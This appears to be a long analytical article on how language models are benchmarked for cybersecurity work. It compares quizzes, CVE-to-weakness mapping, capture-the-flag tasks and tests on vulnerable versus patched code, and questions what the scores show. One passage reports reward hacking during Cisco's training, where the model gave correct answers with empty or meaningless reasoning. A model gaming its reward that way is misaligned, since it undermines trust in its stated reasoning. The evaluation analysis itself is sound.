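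F1 combines the share of the model's list that is correct with the share of the correct list that the model found. Suppose a model lists five techniques for Janicab, and three of them are among the four correct ones. The two shares are 0.6 and 0.75, so F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. GPT-4 scored close to that across all 60 descriptions, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.31 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.16, a much wider spread than on the quiz.

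For the attribution task, Alam and colleagues took 50 published reports on attacks, replaced the names of the groups and their campaigns with placeholders, and asked the models to name the group responsible. Security companies give the same group different names, so "OilRig" counted as correct for a group that the answer key lists as CHRYSENE. Naming a related group counted as "plausible". GPT-4 was correct on 26 of the 50 reports and at least plausible on 43. With only 50 reports, its 52% accuracy has a standard error of about seven points, so its lead of four reports over GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that it is better at attribution.

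An analyst can do either task without knowing which flaw the attackers used. Janicab, for example, deceived users during installation, and its description mentions no vulnerability.

### Fresh descriptions and a plateau

CTIBench's questions have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed collection with one that researchers can refill from live databases. The vulnerability descriptions in the published version date from January to July 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and very short descriptions, and for the weakness-type task they kept only vulnerabilities with exactly one official type. They also had GPT-5 rewrite ATT&CK entries as short attack stories, which makes it harder for a tested model to answer by matching phrases. A new task asks the tested model to recommend countermeasures.

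The table shows how three of the twelve models did. "Combined" is the plain average of the six results.

| Task | Items | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, five options | 3,000 | 85.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Weakness type | 2,000 | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| Severity | 2,000 | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Attack technique | 500 | 51.6% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Countermeasures (F1) | 500 | 20.2% | 32.6% | 28.4% |
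| Attribution | 100 | 35.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| Combined | | 58.0% | 66.1% | 63.6% |

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at identifying attack techniques but no better at mapping descriptions to weakness types, where it led by 0.3 points with a standard error of about one point for each model. Ambiguous descriptions and debatable official answers, like those for the SonicWall system, may have capped all three models' scores. If so, the task can be used to identify weak models but not to distinguish between strong ones. GPT-5's results on the quiz and the attack stories also call for some caution because it wrote the material and, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge, may have a modest advantage.

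The researchers calculated each severity percentage by dividing the model's average error by 7.7, the width of the range of scores in their data, and subtracting the result from one. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means that its scores were off by about 1.12 points on average, not that 85.4% of them were correct. Official scores ran from 2.3 to 10, so someone who gave every vulnerability a score in the middle would never be wrong by more than about 3.9 points, and would earn roughly 50% or more without reading anything. Because the scale is this generous, the severity results raise every model's combined score.

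AthenaBench also tests a security-trained model, Trend Micro's Llama-Primus-Merged, and the general model it came from, Llama 3.1 8B. The further training raised the combined score from 38.8% to 43.7%. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 56.6% on weakness types and from 16.4% to 33.8% on attack techniques, but fell slightly on severity. Correct attributions fell from 24 out of 100 to 17, which could be chance. A developer could fairly advertise the result on weakness types as a gain of nearly 14 points in identifying the root causes of vulnerabilities. None of the six tasks includes a program to analyse, so the result doesn't show that the model is better at analysing software, though a buyer might read it that way.

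Web search helped GPT-5 a great deal on some tasks. It identified 63 of the 100 groups instead of 39, and its countermeasures score rose from 32.6% to 51.9%. In one countermeasures item, an intruder plugs a remote-control device into a computer. Without search, GPT-5 recommended dividing up the network, which is sensible but not the official answer. With search, it found an ATT&CK page about such devices and gave the countermeasure listed there, limiting hardware installation. The researchers didn't allow search on the weakness and severity tasks, because the model could have looked up the official answers in the National Vulnerability Database.

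### A CVE number with and without its record

*CTIARENA*, a benchmark first published in 2025 by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, centres on the same contrast. They wrote 691 questions in nine tasks and tested ten models, in many cases both from memory and with reference material. One task is again to match a vulnerability to its weakness type, but the basic question identifies the vulnerability only by its number. An example is "Which CWE is the root cause of CVE-2025-52988?", which has the same form as the earlier question about CVE-1900-1234.

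The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, got 24% right from memory. GPT-5 got 9%, and Llama 3 8B got 1%. When Cheng and colleagues inserted the official record into the prompt, GPT-5 rose to 98%, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached 100%, and Llama 3 8B, a small model, came close to them at 89%.

The model may not have needed to interpret that text. The prompt template has a field for "Related CWEs", followed by their descriptions, so the correct CWE number may often have been in the input. Official records commonly include it. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version with 1,860 questions, shows a sample record for CVE-2024-21762 that includes both its weakness type, CWE-787, and its severity score, 9.8.

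In the expanded version, models averaged 4.5% from memory on the four tasks that link one catalogue to another, about 65% with an ordinary search tool, and 97% with a search tool adapted to the catalogues' vocabulary. The researchers conclude that these tasks mainly test retrieval, meaning whether a system finds the right entry. Comparing two advertised scores for "root cause mapping" therefore requires knowing what information and tools the models had. Scores of 24% on CTIARENA and 72% on CTIBench can both be good, because the CTIARENA model had only a number while the CTIBench model had a description.

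CTIARENA also has two tasks in which the model has to match a passage from a report on an attack to a CWE or ATT&CK entry. With the most effective search method, GPT-5's score rose from 64% to 76% on one task and from 83% to 90% on the other, compared with answering from memory. Reference material helped less here, probably because the passages describe events in everyday language and the model has to work out which entry they correspond to. Poorly chosen material could also cause errors. For example, some models switched to the wrong weakness when a search returned text about password policies for a passage about single-factor login.

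### The value of sorting known vulnerabilities

These benchmarks test necessary work, including classifying vulnerabilities by type and scoring their severity. The CWE catalogue has more than 900 categories, and Alam and colleagues point out that the organisations handling vulnerability records don't assign these categories accurately at scale. Software makers can use accurate classifications to see which mistakes their programmers keep making, and severity scores help companies decide what to repair first. A model that could draft classifications and scores for the records NIST doesn't prioritise would save analysts time.

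Connecting reports can also reveal patterns that no single report contains. In one case from Cheng and colleagues, a search system linked a 2023 report on the Magniber ransomware to reports from 2017 and 2021. Together, the three reports showed that the malware family had stayed active for six years while its operators kept changing how they broke into systems. The search system linked the reports by matching names and aliases, which did not require finding a new flaw in any program.

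A bug finder needs some of these skills near the end of the job, to check whether the bug is already on record and to describe it for others. A company that wants a model for threat-intelligence work should test it with the databases and search tools its analysts use. People should also check its answers, since even GPT-5 disagreed with the official weakness type on more than a quarter of AthenaBench's descriptions.

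## Whether higher quiz scores go with better hands-on performance

Teams that train a model on security text usually publish its benchmark scores beside those of the general model they started from, and some scores rise a great deal. To judge whether the rise reflects practical skill, it helps to check which scores rose, what the training text had in common with those tests, and how well high-scoring models break into working systems.

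### Reported scores of security-trained models

Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B, a Llama model, on 5 billion tokens of security text. The Cisco team then built versions that follow instructions, including one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this reasoning model with Llama 3.3 70B, a general model almost nine times as large. The two scored about the same on CTIBench's quiz, 69.1% for the Cisco model and 69.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. On CTIBench's weakness-type task, the Cisco model scored 75.3%, higher than both Llama 3.3 70B (68.4%) and GPT-5 (72.8%).

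Other teams have published similar gains. *RedSage* describes a model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* presents CyberPal 2.0, four models from IBM with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested Trend Micro's Llama-Primus for comparison in their report on another Cisco model, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the general model and the second is for the security-trained one.

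| Security-trained model | General model | Weakness type | CTIBench quiz | CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 → 72.0% | 62.3 → 66.2% | 84.8 → 84.8% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.1 → 75.3% | 60.7 → 69.1% | 85.1 → 84.3% |
| RedSage-8B-Base | Qwen3 8B Base | 63.5 → 78.4% | 68.8 → 71.0% | 92.0 → 92.6% |
| CyberPal 2.0 4B | Qwen3 4B | 50.0 → 81.2% | 61.9 → 69.7% | 87.4 → 87.8% |
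| Llama-Primus-Merged | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.8 → 66.6% | 61.7 → 64.3% | 84.7 → 85.6% |

The rows come from five reports with different test set-ups, so scores can be compared only within a pair. The extra training did not raise security knowledge evenly. All five models gained at least nine points on weakness types, while their CyberMetric scores changed by less than one point. The three larger CyberPal models show a similar pattern, with gains of between 15 and 23 points on weakness types and changes of less than 1.5 points on CyberMetric.

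None of the benchmarks listed in the three Cisco reports requires a model to find a bug in a program. The closest is HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short pieces of code. The reasoning model scored 79.9% on it and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 82.3%, each with a margin of error of about three points, so there is no sign that the 22-point gain on weakness types came with better programming. *RedSage* leaves capture-the-flag tests out of its comparison of security benchmarks because they are interactive, and its main results include no bug-finding tests.

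IBM's main results for CyberPal don't include any bug-finding tests either. They do go beyond standard benchmarks. In one test, the model matches threat reports to ATT&CK techniques, and in another it rescores a known vulnerability for a particular product. The 4B model gained nearly nine points on the first. Both tests start from something that people have already found and written up. IBM also states that it avoided training offensive capabilities. The Llama-Primus comparisons by Cisco, by the RedSage team and in AthenaBench cover quizzes, threat intelligence and general skills, but not bug finding.

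These companies mostly don't claim otherwise. Kassianik and colleagues describe pilot projects in which their model summarises alerts, drafts reports and checks configurations, and they list security-related coding tasks as future work.

### Training and test questions from the same pages

A developer might train a model on text that includes MITRE's page on CWE-120, the weakness behind the lamp-name bug, while a benchmark maker separately gives GPT-4o the same page and asks it for multiple-choice questions. Even if no question has leaked and the developer has never seen the benchmark, the model has an advantage because it was trained on the page that contains the answer. This source overlap is common in security because a handful of public catalogues supply both training text and quiz questions. CTIBench's quiz comes largely from ATT&CK and CWE, and CyberMetric draws on NIST's guidelines.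 Kassianik and colleagues kept CVE pages in their training data and also repeated good text about attackers' techniques so that it would appear more often in training.

The overlap between training data and quiz questions is easiest to see in *RedSage*. The team collected 28,637 documents, including MITRE's catalogues, penetration test write-ups and security tool manuals. They trained the model on these documents and on 266,000 conversations that language models had generated from them, and they also used the documents to write their own quiz, RedSage-Bench. To limit leakage, they deleted any training conversation whose opening question was nearly the same as a test question, but the facts needed to answer the test questions stayed in the training data.

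Even so, training on the documents raised the base model's score on this quiz only from 84.2% to 85.2%. Qwen's developers had already trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, which probably included many of the same public pages. Overlap between the training documents and the quiz's sources helps most when the base model was not already trained on the material.

More directly, a model can be trained on the test itself. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public fine-tuning datasets for benchmark questions. Primus-Reasoning, a dataset from the makers of Llama-Primus, contained exact matches for 83% of the items in CTIBench's weakness-type and severity tasks. Its makers had openly said that they built it from CTIBench. A model trained on this dataset has therefore already practised many of the questions that determine its CTIBench score.

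Looser matching can raise false alarms, though. A search of Tülu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset, for text with similar meaning flagged 28% of the 500 CyberMetric questions. When a language model checked the matches, it confirmed only 0.6%. Security texts share so much vocabulary that such a search can match passages with little else in common.

New test items can show how much of a gain comes from remembering particular records. Yang and colleagues built a second weakness-type test from 3,000 entries, mostly from 2025. Their reasoning model scored 70.4% on it and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47.3%. This 23-point gap is about as large as the 22-point gap on CTIBench's 2024 descriptions, so the model has learned something that carries over to new descriptions, and memory of individual CVE records can't explain much of the improvement.

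The model may partly have learned how analysts classify bugs. The lamp-name bug fits both CWE-120 and CWE-787, and a model that has read thousands of records can learn which number analysts tend to choose for that kind of description. CyberPal's training was close to direct practice for the quizzes. Some of its examples came from a graph that links attack techniques, weaknesses and vulnerabilities across the public catalogues, and IBM's researchers turned paths through the graph into worked answers. In the first stage of training for Cisco's reasoning model, over a quarter of the two million examples were about security, including multiple-choice questions on CVE, CWE and ATT&CK entries.

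In the second stage of that training, a program rewarded the model whenever its final answer was correct. The model began giving correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalizing reasoning that was missing, very short or repetitive. But the penalty doesn't check that the written reasoning led to the answer, so a correct CWE number with a tidy explanation is weaker evidence of analysis than it looks.

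Weerawardhena and colleagues at Cisco noticed that when they used a lot of security data in fine-tuning, their knowledge tests became less useful for judging how well a model generalised and for choosing between candidate models. Partly for that reason, they kept the amount of such data low. A gain on a quiz or a mapping task after security training therefore shows that the model has learned more of the catalogues' content and conventions, but finding out whether it can do anything new with a program requires testing it on one.

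### CAIBench

Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, gave some of the same models both kinds of test. CAIBench, published in October 2025, is a collection of existing and new benchmarks in five categories:

- Knowledge: SecEval, the first 4,500 questions of CyberMetric's largest set, and CTIBench's quiz and weakness-type task.
- Capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks a prepared system to reveal a secret string. They include 23 introductory tasks called Base, 27 tasks on robots, and the more advanced Cybench, which AI companies often use to test their own models.
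- Ten simulated networks that the model has to break into in several stages.
- Matches in which two teams of models attack each other's servers while defending their own.
- Privacy: finding and masking personal data in text.

Each model had one attempt at each capture-the-flag task, working in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The results include eight models, but only four have both quiz and Cybench scores.

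| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | CTIBench quiz | Weakness type | Base | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 67% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 75% | 74% | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 58% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 71% | 67% | 63% | 45% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that knowledge of security does not imply the ability to attack and defend, stressing the drop from 70–89% on the quizzes to 20–50% on practical tasks. The size of that drop is poor evidence for the conclusion because the two scales are unrelated. A blind guesser gets 25% on CyberMetric and 0% on Cybench, and the makers of either test could have raised or lowered its scores by choosing easier or harder items. If each model's Cybench score were exactly five times the amount by which its CyberMetric score exceeded 83, the drop would be just as large, yet either score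 could be calculated from the other.

Someone choosing among these four models by quiz score could easily have picked a weaker attacker. Alias0 beat alias1 by six points on SecEval and two on CTIBench's quiz, but it solved fewer than half as many Cybench tasks and scored 30% on the simulated networks, against alias1's 50%. GPT-5 had the lowest CyberMetric score of the four but the best result on the networks, 60%.

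The researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes alias0, alias1 and the harness in which the models attempted the tasks. One of the paper's headline results is that alias1 in this harness scored 2.6 times as many points as the next best competitor in the attack-and-defence matches. That figure compares alias1's best results from four matches with each rival's score from its only match. Averaged over the four matches, alias1 took about 70% of the points, which is still a clear win. A harness tuned for one company's models could lower the practical scores of the others, but none of this makes the quiz scores wrong.

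Capture-the-flag tasks also differ from bug finding. A player knows that the system has a vulnerability and that finding it will reveal a flag, whereas someone reading ExampleHub's 200,000 lines doesn't know whether there is one to find. Many of the tasks involve cryptography or recovering hidden data, and the solution may already be known. For example, four of the six robot tasks that alias1 solved used flaws with CVE numbers from 2020. Capture-the-flag tasks do require the model to act on a running system and get a result that a program can check, which is more than any quiz requires.

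Practical scores have also risen. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, reportedly solved every Cybench task it was tested on in April 2026. The gap that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found is therefore specific to the models they tested. It is still hard to infer practical performance from quiz scores, because two models with 88% on CyberMetric solved 14% and 10% of the Cybench tasks, and a third with 89% solved 31%.

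### Correlations over four models

A correlation puts a number on how closely two scores move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise in perfect step). For scores *x* and *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

The four CyberMetric scores average 88, so alias1, alias0, GPT-5 and Qwen3 differ from the average by 1, 0, −1 and 0. Their Cybench scores average 20.75 and differ from it by 10.25, −6.75, 7.25 and −10.75. Multiplying the differences pair by pair and adding them up gives 10.25 − 7.25 = 3. The squares add up to 2 and 318.75, so *r* = 3/√637.5, or about 0.12. Here are the results for all the knowledge tests, with the easier Base tasks alongside:

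| Knowledge test | Correlation with Cybench | Correlation with Base |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| SecEval | −0.40 | 0.56 |
| CTIBench quiz | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| CTIBench weakness type | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Someone could quote the first column to argue that quizzes are useless, or the second to defend them. SecEval's correlation changes sign between the two. Cybench and Base are both sets of capture-the-flag tasks, but over these four models they correlate with each other at only 0.53.

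Four models are too few to show whether quiz scores go with Cybench scores. With four models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.95 to 0.97. A correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none in the table does. The Cybench scores are also imprecise because they cover only 35 tasks. The gap between alias1 and GPT-5 is one task in alias1's favor, and alias1's score of 31% has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

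The CyberMetric scores also fall in a narrow range, so small changes in them can change the correlation a lot. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues round the scores to whole percentages, and the unrounded scores could give a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. GPT-5's score is also doubtful. It got 87% in CAIBench, but Yang and colleagues measured 94.1% on CyberMetric's 2,000-question set. It also scored 61% on weakness types in CAIBench and 73–74% elsewhere, which suggests that CAIBench's prompt or its method of reading answers lowered GPT-5's scores. Replacing the 87% with 94.1% raises the correlation between CyberMetric and Cybench from 0.12 to 0.60.

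A narrow range also hides a relationship that really exists. Suppose that quiz scores and practical scores correlate at *r* across a wide range of models, and that we then look only at models with similar quiz scores. If *u* is the spread of quiz scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one, the correlation we should expect to see is

*r*ₙ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

The standard deviation of the four CyberMetric scores is about 0.8 points. If the standard deviation across models in general were 5 points, *u* would be 0.16, and a strong overall correlation of 0.8 would shrink to about 0.2 in the narrow group. The correlation shrinks because models in the narrow group hardly differ in what the quiz measures, but differ as much as models in general in everything else that affects a practical task, such as how well they use tools or recover from a failed attempt. The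 formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout.

### The case for a correlation

Quiz scores and practical scores probably rise together across models in general, because larger and better-trained models tend to know more, write better code and follow long instructions more reliably. General ability is also the obvious candidate for the single factor behind most of the variation in Berriche and colleagues' results, and it very likely has some effect on practical work.

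If CAIBench had included a small model that scored 70% on CyberMetric and solved no Cybench tasks, which would not be unusual, the correlation would have risen from 0.12 to 0.73. The quiz would then look like a good predictor. It would distinguish the weak model from the other four, but it would be no better than before at choosing among those four, which scored between 87% and 89%. Buyers mostly have to choose among models with similarly high scores, because nearly every current model they might consider does well on the quiz.

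Security training can weaken the link between quiz scores and general ability, because it raises scores by teaching the catalogues that the quizzes draw on. CyberPal's 4-billion-parameter model scored 81% on weakness types, while GPT-5 scored 73–74% in other teams' tests. A rule fitted to general models would predict from these scores that the small model is the better hacker, but few people would trust that prediction without hands-on evidence.

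A model can also become a stronger reasoner without gaining on a quiz. DeepSeek developed DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 to reason at length, but in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, R1 scored 80.6% on the 11,050-question quiz CSEBenchmark, while V3 scored 84.9%. The test was a little unfair to R1, because the researchers used only one prompting method for it and took the best of three for the other models. They also counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it every time they asked.

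To settle the question, a study would have to count the bugs that many models find in real programs using the same harness. It would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.5 from zero. It should also report the correlation among models with similar quiz scores, and keep security-trained models separate from general ones. For a single security-trained model, it takes less work to compare its performance on practical tasks with that of its parent model.

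### Supplying the missing knowledge

If missing facts cause a model to fail at practical tasks, supplying the facts should help. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* reports such an experiment with four models and three existing tests. VulDetectBench consists of questions about vulnerabilities in 1,000 pieces of real code. SecLLMHolmes uses different prompts to make 120 cases from 15 real vulnerabilities, with the code before and after each fix. The third test is CTIBench's weakness-type task.

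The researchers first ran each model on the tests and noted its wrong answers. They then built a searchable database of CSEBenchmark questions, with their correct answers, from the topics on which the model had scored below 90%. For each wrong answer, they added the five most relevant entries to the prompt and asked the question again. One entry, for instance, was the advice to set a pointer to null after freeing the memory it points to. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

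| Model | VulDetectBench | SecLLMHolmes | Weakness type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 387 of 495 (78%) | 20 of 65 (31%) | 57 of 758 (8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 314 of 373 (84%) | 15 of 59 (25%) | 64 of 434 (15%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128 of 439 (29%) | 16 of 66 (24%) | 35 of 350 (10%) |
| GPT-4o | 62 of 405 (15%) | 18 of 73 (25%) | 22 of 248 (9%) |

Facts plausibly help, because someone who doesn't know what happens when a program uses freed memory is unlikely to suspect that flaw in a piece of code. But the researchers asked again only where a model had been wrong, so they didn't measure how many right answers the added facts would have spoiled. When the choice is between "vulnerable" and "safe", any change to a wrong answer makes it right, and a prompt about dangerous pointers may simply push a model towards "vulnerable". Llama 3.1 8B corrected 314 answers on VulDetectBench, but it would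 have gained nothing if the same additions had spoiled half of its 627 right answers. A second run with irrelevant facts in the prompt would also have shown how many answers change when a model is simply asked again.

GPT-4o, the strongest model, also gained the least on VulDetectBench when the researchers supplied the knowledge it seemed to lack. It still missed 343 of the 405 questions it had first answered wrong, so most of its mistakes about the code probably had other causes.

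The error counts from before the extra facts also allow a comparison that CAIBench couldn't offer, because these four models have very different quiz scores: 53% for Llama 3.2 3B, 69% and 80% for the two larger Llamas, and 85% for GPT-4o. Across the four models, quiz scores correlate at 0.99 with accuracy at assigning weakness types to written descriptions of bugs. The quiz was a much poorer guide to accuracy on the two tests where models had to judge the code itself, with correlations of 0.60 for VulDetectBench and −0.54 for SecLLMHolmes. With four models, only the 0.99 correlation is high enough to mean much. On SecLLMHolmes, GPT-4o had the most wrong answers, 73 out of 120, despite having the best quiz score, and Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest, 59.

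## Asking a model whether a piece of code is vulnerable

Some benchmarks give the model code instead of a description of a flaw and ask whether the code is vulnerable. A good score is stronger evidence that the model can find bugs than a good score on matching descriptions to CWE numbers, because nobody has described the flaw to the model. But the tester chooses the function and nobody runs the program, so a correct answer doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw.

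### The fixed version as a control

If a test consists of 100 flawed functions, a model that always answers "vulnerable" gets a perfect detection rate. Adding 100 safe functions lowers its accuracy to 50%, but its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, is still 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67, and could be mistaken for a decent result.

The source of the safe functions also matters. If they are unrelated to the flawed ones, a model can do well by learning that long functions full of memory operations are usually labeled "vulnerable". *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) tested ten models on a balanced but unpaired set of C and C++ functions. Before fine-tuning, eight of the ten had an F1 below 0.67, the score for answering "vulnerable" every time. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.70 to 0.93, but the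 fine-tuning input included commit messages, which often state what a change repairs.

A vulnerable-patched pair removes most such clues. For the lamp-name bug, the vulnerable version of `set_name` would lack the line `if (len > sizeof name) return;` and the patched version would include it. The model sees one version at a time and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced this method and the PrimeVul dataset, and found that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing even when it reasoned step by step.

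Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They compared each model with an imaginary one that flags any function with probability *p*, whichever version it sees. Such a model gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and gets it backwards just as often. Its net score, the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets backwards, is therefore zero for any *p*. The table shows some of the results, with net scores in percentage points. Some rows don't add up to 100% because a few answers were unreadable or tied.

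| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Backwards | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
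| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 9.2% | 79.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.7% | 91.5% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.3 | 0.66 |

The F1 column is nearly useless for comparing these models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a higher F1 than Claude Opus 4.8, even though only Opus can sometimes tell the two versions in a pair apart. Across six sets of pairs and seven models, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions as vulnerable and at only 0.16 with how often it got both right.

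Cisco's security-trained reasoning model beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 22 points at naming weakness types from descriptions, but its lead in the last two rows is 1.6 points, about one standard error. The seven security-trained models in the study had net scores between −3 and +4. Whatever Cisco's model learned about classifying bugs didn't noticeably help it tell flawed code from fixed code.

Nearly all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have if the two verdicts were independent, so they were mostly reacting to the code the two versions share. In `set_name`, for example, a model might flag the `memcpy` into a small array whether or not a length check comes first.

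Low scores on isolated functions don't show the most a model can do. Some pairs can't be judged without the code that calls the function, and nobody measured how well people do on these pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a multi-agent system that first works out what the code is supposed to do. It got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, while the seven models they tested on 200 of those pairs got between 7% and 18%. Showing a model both versions side by side could inflate its score, because the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the 1,000 pairs and the model could do very well just by calling the shorter one vulnerable.

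### Linux kernel code in context

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) introduces CWE-Trace, a benchmark that includes more of the surrounding code. It has 834 samples (417 pairs) from vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, with 628 samples from vulnerabilities dated 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. Two reviewers checked the samples and removed changes unrelated to security.

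One of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-41010, shows why context matters. The relevant lines are in two files:

```c
/* include/net/tcx.h */
bool miniq_active;                   /* after the fix: u32 miniq_active; */

/* net/sched/sch_ingress.c */
tcx_miniq_set_active(entry, true);   /* after the fix: tcx_miniq_inc(entry); */
```

The second file marks an entry as active, and the first file stores that mark as a yes-or-no value, which can't record how many parts of the kernel are using the entry. If two parts use it and one finishes, the mark changes to "no", and the kernel may free memory that the other part still needs. Someone who reads only the second file can't see this use-after-free bug, because marking the entry as active looks harmless there.

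Zibaeirad and Vieira asked eight models about each sample twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "Check for CWE-416 Use After Free". Seven of the models had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the eighth was GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data ends around 2022, had the best overall score. It scored 52.1%, against 50% for guessing. The standard error is roughly one point, so luck could explain the difference from guessing, especially as this was the best of eight results.

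Models with almost the same overall score could behave in opposite ways. On the older samples without hints, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.6%. The DeepSeek model flagged 96.1% of the flawed code but cleared only 4.5% of the fixed code, so it would send a security team a large number of false reports. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the flawed code and cleared 93.6% of the fixed code, so it would rarely report anything.

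The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each of five public collections of labelled code, and none of the 15 resulting variants scored above 50.4%. Fine-tuning could greatly change how often a model flagged code without making it more accurate. On the 2025 samples without hints, Llama 3.1 8B flagged nothing after training on PrimeVul, but after training on a collection called VDISC it flagged 97% of the flawed code and 98% of the fixed code.

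Fine-tuning raised Qwen3 4B's score from 11.9% to between 40% and 50%, mostly by getting the model to give a verdict. Its original score was so low because it often gave none, which counted as wrong.

Missing context doesn't explain these results, because the samples included the other functions and definitions that a fix touched. The eight models did about as badly on samples with one function as on samples that spanned several functions or files. But CWE-Trace tested no strong models, so it is weak evidence about them, and Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 had some success on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs.

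### Naming the flaw from code

CWE-Trace also asked models for a ranked list of weakness types for each flawed sample. GPT-4.1-mini did best on the 2025 samples, ranking the right type first 14.71% of the time. Two of the eight models never ranked it first.

The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure for exact answers, "below 1.3%". This can't be true of every model on the 2025 samples, because GPT-4.1-mini scored higher. The figure may refer to the older samples, which cover 74 weakness types instead of 19, but the paper doesn't say which samples or models the figure covers.

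Even 14.71% is lower than the score from always answering CWE-416 (use-after-free). The paper's counts imply that about 35 of the 103 flawed samples from 2025 are use-after-free bugs, so that answer would have scored about 34%. The models scored higher when they only had to choose the right broad family of weaknesses. StarCoder2 did so for 61.0% of the 2025 samples, but 60.2% of those samples belong to a single family, so always naming that family would have scored almost as well.

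Small models are far better at naming a weakness from a written description. Cisco's reasoning model, for instance, scored about 75% on CTIBench. According to *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (2026), even a model with 125 million parameters can compete with large language models on that task.

Llama 3.1 8B named the right vulnerability type for 53% of the descriptions in CTIBench, but its mean reciprocal rank on the 2025 kernel code was 5.52%. This measure averages a score for each sample, which is one point if the right type comes first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. The model therefore put the right type first for at most 5.52% of the samples. The tests use different bugs, and kernel bugs are hard, but a gap this large suggests that most of the difficulty is in finding the flaw.

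### False reports in ordinary code

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) compared stronger general models with their own security-trained model, which came first. They work at SuperIntel, a company that makes security-trained models, and they argue that cybersecurity needs such models.

The test has 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe. A model got credit for a vulnerable function only if it also named the exact weakness type. The last column of the table applies each false positive rate to 1,000 functions of which only one is vulnerable.

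| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | False reports per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 97 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 278 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 333 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 361 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 430 |
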